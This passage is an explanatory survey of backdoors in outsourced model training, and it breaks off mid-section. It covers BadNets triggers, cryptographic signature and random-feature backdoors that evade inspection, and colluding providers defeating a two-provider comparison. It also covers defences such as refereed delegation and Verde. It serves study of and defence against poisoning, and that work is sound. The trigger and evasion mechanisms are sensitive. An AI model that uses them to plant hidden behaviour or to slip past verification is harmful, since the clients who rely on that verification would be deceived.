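# Using two outsourced training providers to check each other: the non-collusion assumption and what happens when it fails

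## Outsourced training and the idea of checking one provider against another

Outsourced training means paying an outside company to train a machine-learning model. The client sends its data, a description of the model's architecture (the number, size and type of its layers) and training settings such as the learning rate. The provider trains the model on its own computers and sends back the weights, the numbers that determine the model's output for any input. Researchers also call the provider the server, the prover, the trainer or the cloud. Clients outsource training because most organisations lack the necessary hardware and expertise. As a result, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a small number of institutions train networks for everybody else.

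A provider that runs the training can also tamper with it. A client that cannot train a model itself can check for tampering by giving the same job to a second provider and comparing the results. This works only if the two providers do not cheat in the same way, which the client has to assume because it cannot confirm it from the models.

### What the client gets back

Much outsourced training today is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a client's own data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes services where the client uploads data and settings and can use the tuned model only through an online interface; the weights of a proprietary model never leave the provider. Such a client can compare the answers of two models but cannot inspect the weights of either. Most methods for comparing providers assume the older arrangement, in which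 the client receives the weights.

The finished weights are of limited help to a client checking how a model was trained. Training is a long series of small adjustments, each computed from a small batch of examples, and the weights show only the final result. The client lacks the hardware to repeat the training. Exact repetition would mostly fail anyway, because parallel computation and rounding make even two honest runs differ slightly. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* that a dishonest provider can exploit this variation to poison the model. The client also cannot safely infer the training data from the weights. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) discusses a forgery in which somebody constructs a different sequence of batches that produces the same weights. If the forgery succeeds,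 the weights appear consistent both with training that included a given example and with training that did not.

A provider could keep records to prove what it did. The first scheme for this was proof-of-learning, but researchers found ways to fake it with little computation, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) then developed stronger checks, including one that requires the trainer to commit to a random seed in advance. Their checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature, but the provider must cooperate from the start to make that commitment. Full cryptographic proof still takes too much computation for large models. Jin and colleagues cite a system that takes up to 15 extra minutes for each token (a word or part of a word) that a 13-billion-parameter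 model produces.

### A backdoor in a digit reader

The most important kind of tampering here is the backdoor, which is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger can be a pattern, a phrase or a subtler change to the input. Research on backdoors in outsourced training goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), and the smallest example in that paper is still the clearest illustration of the idea.

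Gu and colleagues played the dishonest provider in training a network to read handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels. Trained honestly, the network is right 99.5% of the time. They copied some of the training images, lit up one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where ordinary images are always dark, and changed the labels so that, for example, a 1 with the bright pixel was labelled as a 5. Then they trained the network on the ordinary and altered images together. They did this for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases fell slightly. On images with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's digit at least 99.91% of the time.

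Such an attack is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of n triggered inputs x′ to which the model f assigns the attacker's target label t (f(x′) = t). In the digit example, the rate is above 99.9%. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) aims to detect any backdoor that succeeds more often than guessing, which with ten classes means a rate above 10%.

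The client had fixed the architecture, so the attacker could not add a second network to detect the trigger. The training had to encode the trigger detector in the weights of the network the client had ordered. It succeeded, and some filters in the first layer of the digit network responded to the trigger and little else. The method also worked on a less artificial task. Gu and colleagues trained a detector of US traffic signs to read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. With each of three stickers, the detector misread more than 90% of the triggered stop signs, while its average accuracy on clean images stayed within three points of the honestly trained detector's 90%. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

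An accuracy test misses this because the client's test images contain no triggers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The classifier is accurate on the bank's held-out applications, but the company can get any applicant approved by changing the last few bits of the requested amount, and it sells this service. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some kinds of model no efficient inspection can find the backdoor, even with access to the weights.

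### The attacker and the client

The provider in these examples is a training-level adversary, which means it controls the whole training process. A dataset-level adversary can only insert bad examples into the data. Most defences address dataset-level adversaries, and many of them search the training data for suspicious examples. Such a search is useless to a client whose provider can train on different data from what it discloses.

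Gu and colleagues give the attacker two goals. The returned model must reach the client's target accuracy a\* on the client's test set, or the client will reject it at once. Its output must also differ from an honestly trained model's on every input that carries the trigger. The target a\* might come from a contract, from experience, or from a simpler model that the client trained in-house.

To reach that goal, the attacker may do almost anything except change the architecture, including adding and relabeling examples, changing the learning rate or batch size, and writing the weights by hand. Jia and colleagues also exclude backdoors in the software or hardware that the training runs on.

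The attacker knows the training data, architecture and settings because the client sent them, but it does not have the client's test set. Researchers disagree about whether it knows how the client will check the model. In *Lie Detector*, which compares two finished models, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) assume that it does not. Jia and colleagues, whose method repeats parts of the training at several providers, also test it against attackers who know the whole detector. It is safer to assume that the attacker knows the method, since anyone can read it once it is published.

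The client has clean data, a test set and a little computing power, enough to run the returned models and perhaps fine-tune them briefly. Wang and colleagues write that the client has no access to the training data, but in their set-up the client supplies a clean dataset and later fine-tunes both models on a tenth of it. Presumably they mean that the client cannot see what data the provider actually trained on. The client also lacks a clean reference model, which is a copy of the model that it knows was trained honestly.

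### What a second provider adds

A reference model makes the problem much easier. Berta and colleagues imagine a consumer-protection authority that goes "mystery shopping" by ordering a model from a training company as any customer might, then checking whether the company planted a backdoor. The authority trains fewer than 30 models for the same task on its own trusted hardware, some clean and some deliberately poisoned. It then compares the purchased model's median distance from the clean models with a threshold it set using all the models it trained.

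The client of an outsourced training job cannot do this, because if it could train even one trusted model of the right size, it would hardly need the provider. It could run a backdoor detector on the single model it bought, but such detectors have to assume something about what a backdoor looks like, for instance that the trigger is small, and an attacker who controls the training can make that assumption false.

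A model from a second provider can stand in for the missing reference. If both providers train honestly, their models should differ only because of randomness in training. A backdoored model has learned an additional task, so it must behave differently on some inputs from a model that has not. The client can therefore look for any disagreement between the two models without having to guess the form of the backdoor. Jia and colleagues compare this to differential testing, which finds bugs by feeding the same input to several similar programs and seeing which one gives a different output.

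The stand-in is worse than a real reference in two ways. First, the client can't tell from a disagreement alone which of the two models is at fault, so it needs a further test. Second, honest models also disagree a little. The authority in the mystery-shopping case can learn from its pool how much disagreement is normal, but a client with exactly two models has only one comparison and can't judge whether it is normal without a threshold from elsewhere.

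Wang and colleagues list three possible outcomes: both models clean, both backdoored, or one of each. The case of two backdoored models needs splitting, because the comparison fares so differently in its two halves. That makes four:

- Both models are clean. Whatever differences exist come from chance, and the risk is a false alarm.
- One model is backdoored. The other is then the clean reference that the client was missing, although the client does not know which is which.
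- Both are backdoored, differently. Neither is a clean reference, but an input that sets off one backdoor will usually leave the other model behaving normally, so there is still a disagreement to find.
- Both are backdoored alike, with the same trigger and the same target. The two models now agree on triggered inputs as well as on ordinary ones, and from the client's side this looks very much like the case where both are clean.

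"Alike" is a matter of degree. Two providers might share a trigger but not a target, or use triggers that only resemble each other.

### Four things "independent" might mean

Most descriptions of the two-provider check call for "independent" providers. The word can cover several assumptions of quite different strength.

| Assumption | Content | Outcomes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One-honest | At least one provider does exactly what the client asked | Both clean; one backdoored |
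| Distinct-attack | Both may cheat, but not with the same backdoor or settings | The same, and both backdoored differently |
| No-communication | Both may cheat, but they cannot exchange messages while the client questions them | All four |
| None (full collusion) | Both may cheat to a common plan and stay in touch throughout | All four |

The no-communication assumption still lets the providers agree on everything beforehand, so it helps only a client who can ask questions they could not have prepared for. When each provider just hands over a finished set of weights, the client asks no such questions, and the providers can defeat the check by agreeing on a trigger in advance.

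Wang and colleagues speak of "two independent service providers" but do not say which assumption they intend. They cannot be assuming that at least one provider is honest, since they count two backdoored models among the possible outcomes. Jia and colleagues explicitly assume that at least a known fraction r of the n providers is honest, that the providers do not collude, and that the dishonest ones do not use identical backdoors or settings. Later they treat the ban on identical backdoors as a consequence of the ban on collusion, which does not follow, because providers can end up with the same backdoor without colluding. Colluding providers may also pick different backdoors.

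### Agreement, common control and common cause

Collusion, in the strict sense, means that two providers follow a common plan or act under one controller. In the simplest case, two separate companies agree to plant the same trigger, and each has to trust the other to keep quiet. Two brands with one owner, or two firms that take orders from the same government, don't need to negotiate or rely on that trust, and the client may not know they are connected.

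A common cause can corrupt both providers without any agreement between them. It may be a shared supplier, dataset, base model or intruder, and neither provider need know about it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset on a popular site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, so that whoever trains on it unknowingly implants the backdoor. If both providers add that dataset to the client's data, they return models with the same backdoor. A shared base model is another route, and a likely one when, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* notes, only a few laboratories train the foundation models (large general-purpose models) that many others build on.

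A backdoor in a base model can survive retraining for a new task. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector of US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images, slightly better than a model built on a clean base. On images with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the model with the clean base, so the backdoor persisted in weakened form. When they amplified the trigger-detecting neurons in the base model by a factor of 20, the score on triggered images fell to 45.1% and the score on clean images to 68.3%. The network was small and the retraining left its earlier layers unchanged, so these figures are little guide to how a large model would fare under heavier fine-tuning.

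Common causes also make the one-honest assumption insufficient. An honest provider, as defined above, does exactly what it was asked. If the client asks both providers to start from a poisoned base model, or sends them both poisoned data, two honest providers will return the same backdoor. For the comparison to work, at least one provider must be honest and use clean materials.

### "Semi-honest" providers

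Wang and colleagues call their providers semi-honest, a term that already has a settled meaning in cryptography. A semi-honest party, also called honest but curious, follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn secrets from what it sees along the way. In outsourced training, a provider that was semi-honest in this sense would train the model correctly but study the client's data, which would create a privacy problem for the client without putting a backdoor in the model.

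A cryptographer would call a provider that poisons the training data malicious, because it has departed from the protocol. In Wang and colleagues' definition, the provider may plant a backdoor but does not interfere with the detection. This assumption seems to rule out a provider that matches its backdoor to its competitor's, though they don't quite say so. Yet the abstract of the published version refers to "adherence to prescribed training protocols", which is how cryptographers define a semi-honest party and does not describe a company that poisons data.

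In a borderline case constructed by Goldwasser and colleagues, the provider runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that start it off. An auditor who checked the data and the training steps would find nothing wrong. But the provider chose numbers that the protocol required to be random, so it is not semi-honest in the cryptographic sense. A security proof that covers only semi-honest parties therefore does not protect the client against it.

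## What can be proved about two providers, under which assumption

Computer scientists have studied weak clients with powerful, untrusted helpers since the 1980s. They call the client a verifier or referee and the helpers provers. The relationship between the provers heavily affects what the verifier can establish.

### One honest provider

Suppose the client knows that one of its two providers is honest, but not which. If they disagree, a vote would be tied, but the client can break the tie if it can narrow the disagreement down to a single fact it can check itself. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) traces this model of competing provers to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1988) and to Feige and Kilian (1997). Later researchers turned it into refereed delegation, in which two servers run the same program and the client settles their disputes. Verde, for example, finds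 the first training step on which two providers disagree.

Refereed delegation needs a fully specified, deterministic computation. Canetti and colleagues instead ask what a client can do with two finished models that it can only query. In their example, a researcher has two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction means making the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope, so the researcher wants to pick the better model with as few experiments as possible.

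Write f for the truth, h₀ and h₁ for the two models, and D for the distribution of inputs the client cares about. A model's loss L(h) is its expected error against f on inputs from D. In the simplest case (zero-one loss), it is the share of wrong answers. A protocol is an (α, η, β)-refereed learning protocol if the model h\* that the client ends up with satisfies

L(h\*) ≤ α · min(L(h₀), L(h₁)) + η

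with probability at least 1 − β, whichever prover is honest and whatever the other one does.

The main result holds with η = 0 and α = 1 + ε, for any ε > 0. The client looks up the truth on one input and exchanges about (1 + 1/ε²) · poly(d) bits with the provers, where d is the length of an input in bits. With a single prover, the client would have to look up the truth on almost all of the 2^d possible inputs to get the same guarantee. For error measures other than zero-one loss, α rises to 3 + ε.

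When the two models are almost equally good, random testing may not tell them apart, because the inputs on which they differ may be too rare to turn up. The protocol therefore has the provers draw a sample from those inputs. The hard part is making sure that the sample is fair, which comes down to checking a sum over all 2^d inputs. One prover states the total and the subtotals for two halves of the input space. If the total is false, at least one subtotal is false too, and the other prover points to it. They split that half again, and after d rounds a single input remains, which the client checks. This procedure catches a false total as long as the other prover is honest. The client then asks both provers for the true answers on the sampled inputs. If the provers disagree on any of them, the client looks up the answer to one disputed input and believes the prover that got it right.

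Canetti and colleagues also prove that much of the data and computation is unavoidable. A client that sees the truth only on randomly drawn examples, or knows D only through samples, needs at least 1/η true answers, which rules out η = 0. The provers need exponential time in general, even if they can read both models in full, because a faster protocol would also speed up problems such as 3SAT, which computer scientists believe take exponential time. The provers can be fast in special cases, for instance when each model depends on only about log d known input bits, but an image classifier depends on far more.

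A more basic problem for a client worried about backdoors is that the guarantee covers average loss, which a backdoor hardly changes. The digit reader that Gu and colleagues trained without a backdoor was wrong 0.5% of the time, and some of their backdoored versions were wrong slightly less often. A refereed learning protocol could correctly pick one of those versions. If the backdoored model were slightly worse, at 0.54%, either choice would still satisfy the guarantee for ε = 0.1. The client could give triggered inputs more weight in D, but only if it knew the trigger.

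The definition requires one prover to follow the protocol. Canetti and colleagues remark that the guarantees "often seem" to survive when both provers are strategic and have opposing goals, but they don't prove this. Their evidence is a refereed delegation protocol in commercial use, where payments make truth-telling worthwhile, and similar findings from research on debate between AI systems. The claim also wouldn't help against collusion, since colluding providers do not have opposing goals.

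### Providers that cannot talk

*Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson, 1988) introduced the model behind the no-communication assumption. The two provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the verifier starts questioning them.

A standard textbook example shows how isolating two provers helps a verifier check their claim. The provers claim they can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The verifier picks a line at random, asks prover A for the colours of both ends, and asks prover B for the colour of one end, chosen at random. It accepts if A's two colours differ and B's colour matches A's for the same point.

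B does not know which line A was asked about, so B's answers amount to one fixed colouring. If no valid colouring exists, that colouring breaks the rule on at least one of the m lines. When the verifier picks such a line, A must either break the rule or contradict B about one of the ends, and B is asked about that end half the time. Each round therefore catches A and B with probability at least 1/(2m). With 100 lines, they go undetected through 1,000 rounds less than 1% of the time.

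If the provers can talk, none of this holds. B can learn which line A is answering about, and in every round they can invent two different colours for its ends. In general, two provers in constant contact are no better than one. A verifier with one prover can check the problems in the class PSPACE. Babai, Fortnow and Lund (1991) proved that two isolated provers extend this to NEXP, which researchers believe is much larger.

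Two finished models cannot communicate while the client queries them, but this isolation is not enough to expose collusion. In the colouring game, the verifier can also check for itself that joined points have different colours. A client has no such rule for the correct label of an unusual input, so it cannot catch two providers that agreed on a trigger in advance.

To benefit from isolating the providers, the client would have to question them about the training computation itself. The theory covers this in principle, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that proving a training run correct takes the prover considerably more work than doing the run. The client would also have to keep two companies with internet connections from talking to each other, and it is hard to see how a client could do that.

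### Different attacks

The distinct-attack assumption has a precedent in research on compilers, the programs that turn human-readable source code into the binary files that computers run. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) addresses an attack that Ken Thompson described in 1984. A compromised compiler inserts malicious code into the login program whenever it compiles that program, and inserts the whole attack into any new copy of the compiler. The source code of both programs is clean, so nobody can find the attack by reading it.

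Wheeler's check uses a second compiler, T. Call the suspect compiler A and its published source code s.

1. Compile s with A and confirm that the result is identical to A. Otherwise A cannot reproduce itself and the comparison will not work.
2. Compile s with T. The result, B, will not look like A, because T generates code in its own way. But if s really is A's source code, B does the same job as A.
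3. Compile s again, this time with B, and compare the result with A bit for bit.

A and B should do the same job, so they should produce the same file from the same source. If the final file differs from A, either A contains something that is not in s or one of the method's assumptions is false.

T may itself be malicious, since Wheeler requires only that it carry no attack that affects this compilation in the same way as the attack in A. Several kinds of diversity make this assumption more believable. T can come from a different team, or run on different hardware under a different operating system. It can be older than A, since an attacker could hardly have planted a trigger for a compiler that did not exist yet. The client can also make harmless changes to s, such as renaming variables, to disarm triggers that depend on particular text. Wheeler demonstrated the method on tcc, a small C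 compiler, with gcc as the second compiler.

The advice about diversity applies fairly well to training. A client can choose providers with different owners, hardware and software, and can start from a base model older than its contract with either provider. These choices make accidental matches and common causes less likely, but they don't prevent the providers from agreeing to plant matching backdoors during training.

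Wheeler's exact comparison does not carry over to training. His second compilation removes every trace of T's style, because s fully determines what a correct compiler produces. Further training, by contrast, does not make the weights of two honest runs identical, so the client has to tolerate some difference. Repeating short stretches of training from the same starting weights comes closer to Wheeler's conditions.

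Also, Wheeler's method shows only that the binary matches the source. The check still passes if the source contains the attack, as it does when two honest providers train on the same poisoned data.

### Full collusion: what inspection can find

Under full collusion, the client learns nothing from using one provider to check the other and can only inspect what they deliver. Goldwasser and colleagues showed the limits of inspection with two constructions that hide a backdoor from different kinds of inspector. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) distinguishes a black-box inspector, who can only query the model, from a white-box inspector, who also sees every weight and the training data. In both cases, "undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one.

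The signature backdoor uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but not forge one. The dishonest provider treats one part of the model's input as a message and another part as a possible signature. Alongside the classifier, it adds a component that checks the signature and overrides the output if the signature is valid. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature. In the bank example, the company would change the last bits of an application to form a valid signature on the rest of it.

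The construction works for any classifier, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Almost all of modern cryptography makes the same assumption. People who see other applicants' triggered inputs still cannot make their own. Fine-tuning the model after delivery may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a provider can rewrite any network so that gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights) does not change it. The rewrite adds one layer and increases the network's size by at most a constant factor.

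Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a client that can query both a model with a signature backdoor and the original model without it still cannot find an input on which they differ. No second provider could supply a better reference than the original model, so a client that only compares outputs will miss the backdoor even if the second provider is completely honest.

The construction does not hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. There is also less room for the check if the client has fixed the architecture, although Goldwasser and colleagues think it could fit into a large network with little overhead. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working version for image classifiers, built in parallel to the main network, but decoding the trigger adds considerable overhead.

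**The random-feature backdoor.** To fool a white-box inspector, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a simple type of network with one hidden layer, called a random Fourier feature model. It classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

An honest provider draws the gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the wᵢ. A dishonest provider draws the gᵢ and bᵢ with a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction. Adding a secret key to any input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the classification. Distinguishing these numbers from ordinary random ones is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of these lattice problems. A similar construction for one-hidden-layer networks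 with ReLU units, a more common type, relies on the difficulty of finding a sparse signal in noisy data (sparse PCA).

For these networks, comparing finished models fails to detect the attack under every assumption about the providers. The inspector in the theorem may use any polynomial amount of computation, so it would fail even if it trained a clean reference model itself, and an honest second provider gives it nothing new. Collusion does not make the attack easier to find either. If two providers use the same secret, their hidden layers of width m, placed side by side, are one hidden layer of width 2m built with that secret, and the hardness assumption also covers that layer.

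The client can do better by controlling the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways: the client supplies them, the provider proves that it sampled them properly, or several servers generate them jointly by a coin-flipping protocol. The third works as long as at least one server is honest, so the one-honest assumption does help here. The client still has to verify the rest of the training. All this helps only a client that buys computing power alone. If the client also relies on the provider to decide how to train, there is no prescribed computation to verify.

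The random-feature result has important limits. Real networks have many layers, and training normally changes all of them, which might destroy the pattern. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that nobody had evaluated the construction on a real architecture. The key is also easy to steal, because subtracting an original input from its triggered version reveals it. A more damaging criticism, from *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, is that somebody without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead the model) at least as strong as the ones the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage even though it is undetectable.

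### Undetectable backdoors in deeper networks

The 2022 work left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for general models, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to a wide class of networks and to language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works. This obfuscation is far too slow to use. Even the honest models in their comparison have to contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary clients would not request.

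*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* shows how a provider can plant a backdoor in a deep network under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range. The provider picks a secret vector z and draws the first layer so that it maps z almost to zero. Adding z to any input then changes the input a lot but leaves the output nearly unchanged. An honestly drawn matrix also has such vectors, but nobody can find them efficiently. The provider knows one because it chose z before drawing the matrix.

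Even an inspector with unlimited computing power can barely tell the two kinds of model apart. The statistical distance between them is about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, and it shrinks as the compression gets stronger. The owner's advantage over everyone else grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

This power differs from the digit-reader backdoor's. The owner can make two very different inputs look alike to the model, for instance to get a harmful file past a filter, but can't choose an arbitrary label. Colluding providers could also share one z. Their two first layers would then form a single matrix with 2m rows, so the same theorem applies, with the exponent in the advantage halved from n/m to n/(2m). The pair of models would look almost exactly like two honest ones.

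### No detector for every backdoor

These results concern particular cleverly built backdoors. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) instead examines whether one detector could work against all backdoors, and uses no cryptography.

In their set-up, an attacker may replace a fraction γ of the N training examples with examples from another distribution before training, which then proceeds normally. The detector receives the trained weights and some extra clean examples, and must decide whether the attacker acted. Its error α is the probability of a wrong verdict when both cases are equally likely, so guessing gives α = 1/2. To make the result as strong as possible, Pichler and colleagues give the detector the whole training set and the exact clean distribution. They also require the clean and backdoored distributions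 to be almost disjoint, with a total variation distance (0 for identical, 1 for disjoint) of at least 1 − β.

If the number of possible examples |X| is infinite, every detector does no better than guessing for some combination of clean distribution and attack. If |X| is finite, the detector needs at least roughly √(β · |X| · ln(1/(2α))) training examples. Pichler and colleagues computed the exact bound for α = 0.1 and β = 0.001.

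| Dataset | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10⁵ |
| Adult (census records) | 10⁹ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10⁹⁴² |
| CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |

A toy example in the same paper shows how an attacker can exploit a known detector. The detector projects every training example onto one line and tests whether the projections have the right distribution. The attacker shifts its examples so that their projections keep that distribution. The test did not detect the attack (p = 0.24) even when the attacker replaced examples at a rate of one half in a set of 150.

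The theorem is about the worst case. The bound disappears when β = 0, meaning that backdoored examples never occur in clean data, as with the bright pixel in the digit reader. The set-up also fits a client that buys a model trained on someone else's data better than one that supplies its own. A client that supplies the data knows exactly what an honest provider would have trained on, and a second provider can train on the same examples. But a training-level adversary is stronger than the attacker in the theorem.

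Pichler and colleagues conclude that every detector has to assume something about the data or the attack, and that designers should let the attacker adapt to the published detector, not the other way round. The two-provider check relies instead on an assumption about the providers, that they do not collude. If they collude fully, the client must again guess what form the backdoor takes.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

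A client that can make a backdoor harmless may not need to detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proposed adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which neutralises triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that the attacker can also corrupt the model's answers everywhere around a chosen input, so that averaging over neighbouring inputs returns the corrupted answer.

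Their alternative starts from an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. You can compute x + y by picking a random number u and having the program compute (x + u) + (y − u) in three calls. All three are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the most common answer almost always gives the correct sum, without identifying which inputs the program gets wrong.

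When the true labels are close to a linear function, the method estimates the value at a suspicious input x without querying the model there. It picks two random points that lie on a line with x, queries the model at both, and extrapolates to x. Each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the input space, so the attacker has probably not corrupted it. Repeating this and taking the median guards against the cases where a point is corrupted. The number of queries does not depend on the number of input dimensions n, and the client needs no labelled examples, whereas learning the function from scratch would take on the order of n. However, small errors in the model grow by a factor of about n. A refined version reduces this growth when the noise in the true labels is benign.

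*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* contains similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The client gets essentially the same answers whether or not the model had a backdoor. The proofs assume nothing about the provider except that its model is accurate on average, which the client can test, so they hold under full collusion and even with a single provider. But they also assume that the ground truth has a known, simple mathematical form, and clients mostly pay for neural networks when it does not.

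## Repeating the training and settling disagreements with a referee

Some of the backdoors in the previous section are undetectable by any efficient method once the model is finished, but a provider still has to depart from its instructions to plant one. If the client specifies the training completely, down to the random numbers, there is only one correct result. The client can then compare the two providers' computations instead of their models' behaviour. Any difference means that at least one provider didn't follow the instructions, even if the client can't find a backdoor in either model.

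When the two providers' results differ, the client still has to find out which one is correct. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how refereed delegation can do this for ordinary computer programs. The referee settles a disagreement by checking one small step, so it can be too weak to run the program itself. The client gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. The paper's prototype, Quin, did this for Windows programs on live cloud services.

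### From 10,000 training steps to one operation

If two providers start training from the same state and finish in different states, there must be a step where they first diverged. At most one of their results for that step is correct, and a referee can check them by repeating only that step.

The training state consists of the weights and some running averages that the optimizer (the routine that adjusts the weights) keeps. It can take up many gigabytes, so the providers instead send the referee a hash, a 32-byte fingerprint computed from the state. Changing a single bit of the state changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two states with the same hash. A provider that has sent a hash therefore cannot swap in another state later.

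Suppose the training takes 10,000 steps, provider A is honest, and provider B slips a poisoned batch into step 6,200. The final hashes differ, so the referee starts a binary search.

1. It asks both providers for their hash after step 5,000. The hashes match, so the trouble comes later.
2. After step 7,500 the hashes differ, so the trouble lies between steps 5,000 and 7,500.
3. After step 6,250 they differ again, which leaves steps 5,001 to 6,250.
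4. The referee keeps halving the interval. After 14 rounds one step is left, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384 is more than 10,000. A and B agree on the state after step 6,199 and disagree on the state after step 6,200.

B could lie during the search, but this would only change which step the search ends on. The two providers always agree at the start of the remaining interval and disagree at its end. Since A's hashes are all correct, the search must end on a step that takes B from a correct state to a wrong one.

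A single training step of a large model may still be too much computation for the referee, so it searches again inside the step. A step is a fixed sequence of operations such as matrix multiplications. If there are 4,000 of them, another 12 short rounds single out the disputed one, bringing the total to 26. The providers send the inputs to that operation. The referee checks them against the hash that both providers accept, then carries out the operation itself to see whose output is right.

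The later journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a one-round protocol for a class of highly parallel computations, but training is a long chain of steps, each dependent on the last.

### Verde

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted refereed delegation to neural networks in *Verde*. Most of them work for Gensyn, which wants to build a training network out of many untrusted computers, so they have a commercial interest in making the method work.

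Hashing the state after every step would be slow, since each hash takes about 2.5 seconds for a language model with 1 billion parameters and 15 seconds for one with 8 billion. Verde's providers therefore save only a limited number of checkpoints, N. In a dispute they send the referee all N hashes at once, which is quicker than a binary search for fewer than 100 short hashes. The referee finds the first hash that differs. The providers then rerun the steps leading up to it with more closely spaced checkpoints, and the process repeats until the referee finds the single step where they diverged. With N = 100, a run of 10,000 steps needs two rounds, one to narrow the dispute to 100 steps and one to find the step.

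More checkpoints mean more storage but less rerunning. With N = 20, the providers rerun under 6% of the training and store a few hundred gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters, counting only the weights. With N = 100, they rerun about 1% and store a few terabytes.

The search then moves to the individual operations. Each provider describes every operation in the disputed step by its type, its connections to other operations, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint hash already sent is built from these descriptions, so a provider can't change its story between the two levels of the search. The referee looks at the first description on which the providers differ:

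- If they differ about the type of operation or its connections, one provider has built the wrong network, and the referee checks the client's specification.
- If they differ about an input, the referee traces it to its source, which is either the agreed checkpoint, the training data, or an earlier operation whose output both providers have accepted.
- If they differ only about an output, the referee has to compute the operation.

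The poisoned batch in step 6,200 would appear as a disputed input, and the referee could settle it from the client's data without heavy arithmetic. When the referee does have to compute, a single operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The largest operation in most language models can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. The referee also needs access to the network's specification, its starting weights and the training data.

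In Verde, the client supplies the starting weights, so a provider that replaced them with its own to plant the random-feature backdoor would lose the first dispute.

### Why honest providers return different numbers

All of this assumes that two honest providers produce exactly the same bits, but normally they don't. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In the common 32-bit format, (1,000,000,000 − 1,000,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 1,000,000,000 + (−1,000,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because the sum in brackets rounds back to −1,000,000,000.

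A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. Chips differ in core count and memory size, so they split the sum differently and add the parts in a different order. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, data order and random seed. Repeated runs on one type gave identical weights, but runs on different types drifted further apart as training went on. Such models can have similar accuracy but differ on many individual predictions.

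The differences start out tiny. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) compared four types of GPU and found that the outputs of an operation typically differed by 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. But even the smallest difference produces a completely different hash. Unless this is corrected, two honest providers with different chips would end up in dispute, and the referee would find one of them at fault.

### Forcing identical results

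The simplest remedy is to require both providers to use the same type of GPU and the same software. However, a compromised driver or library could then plant the same backdoor at both.

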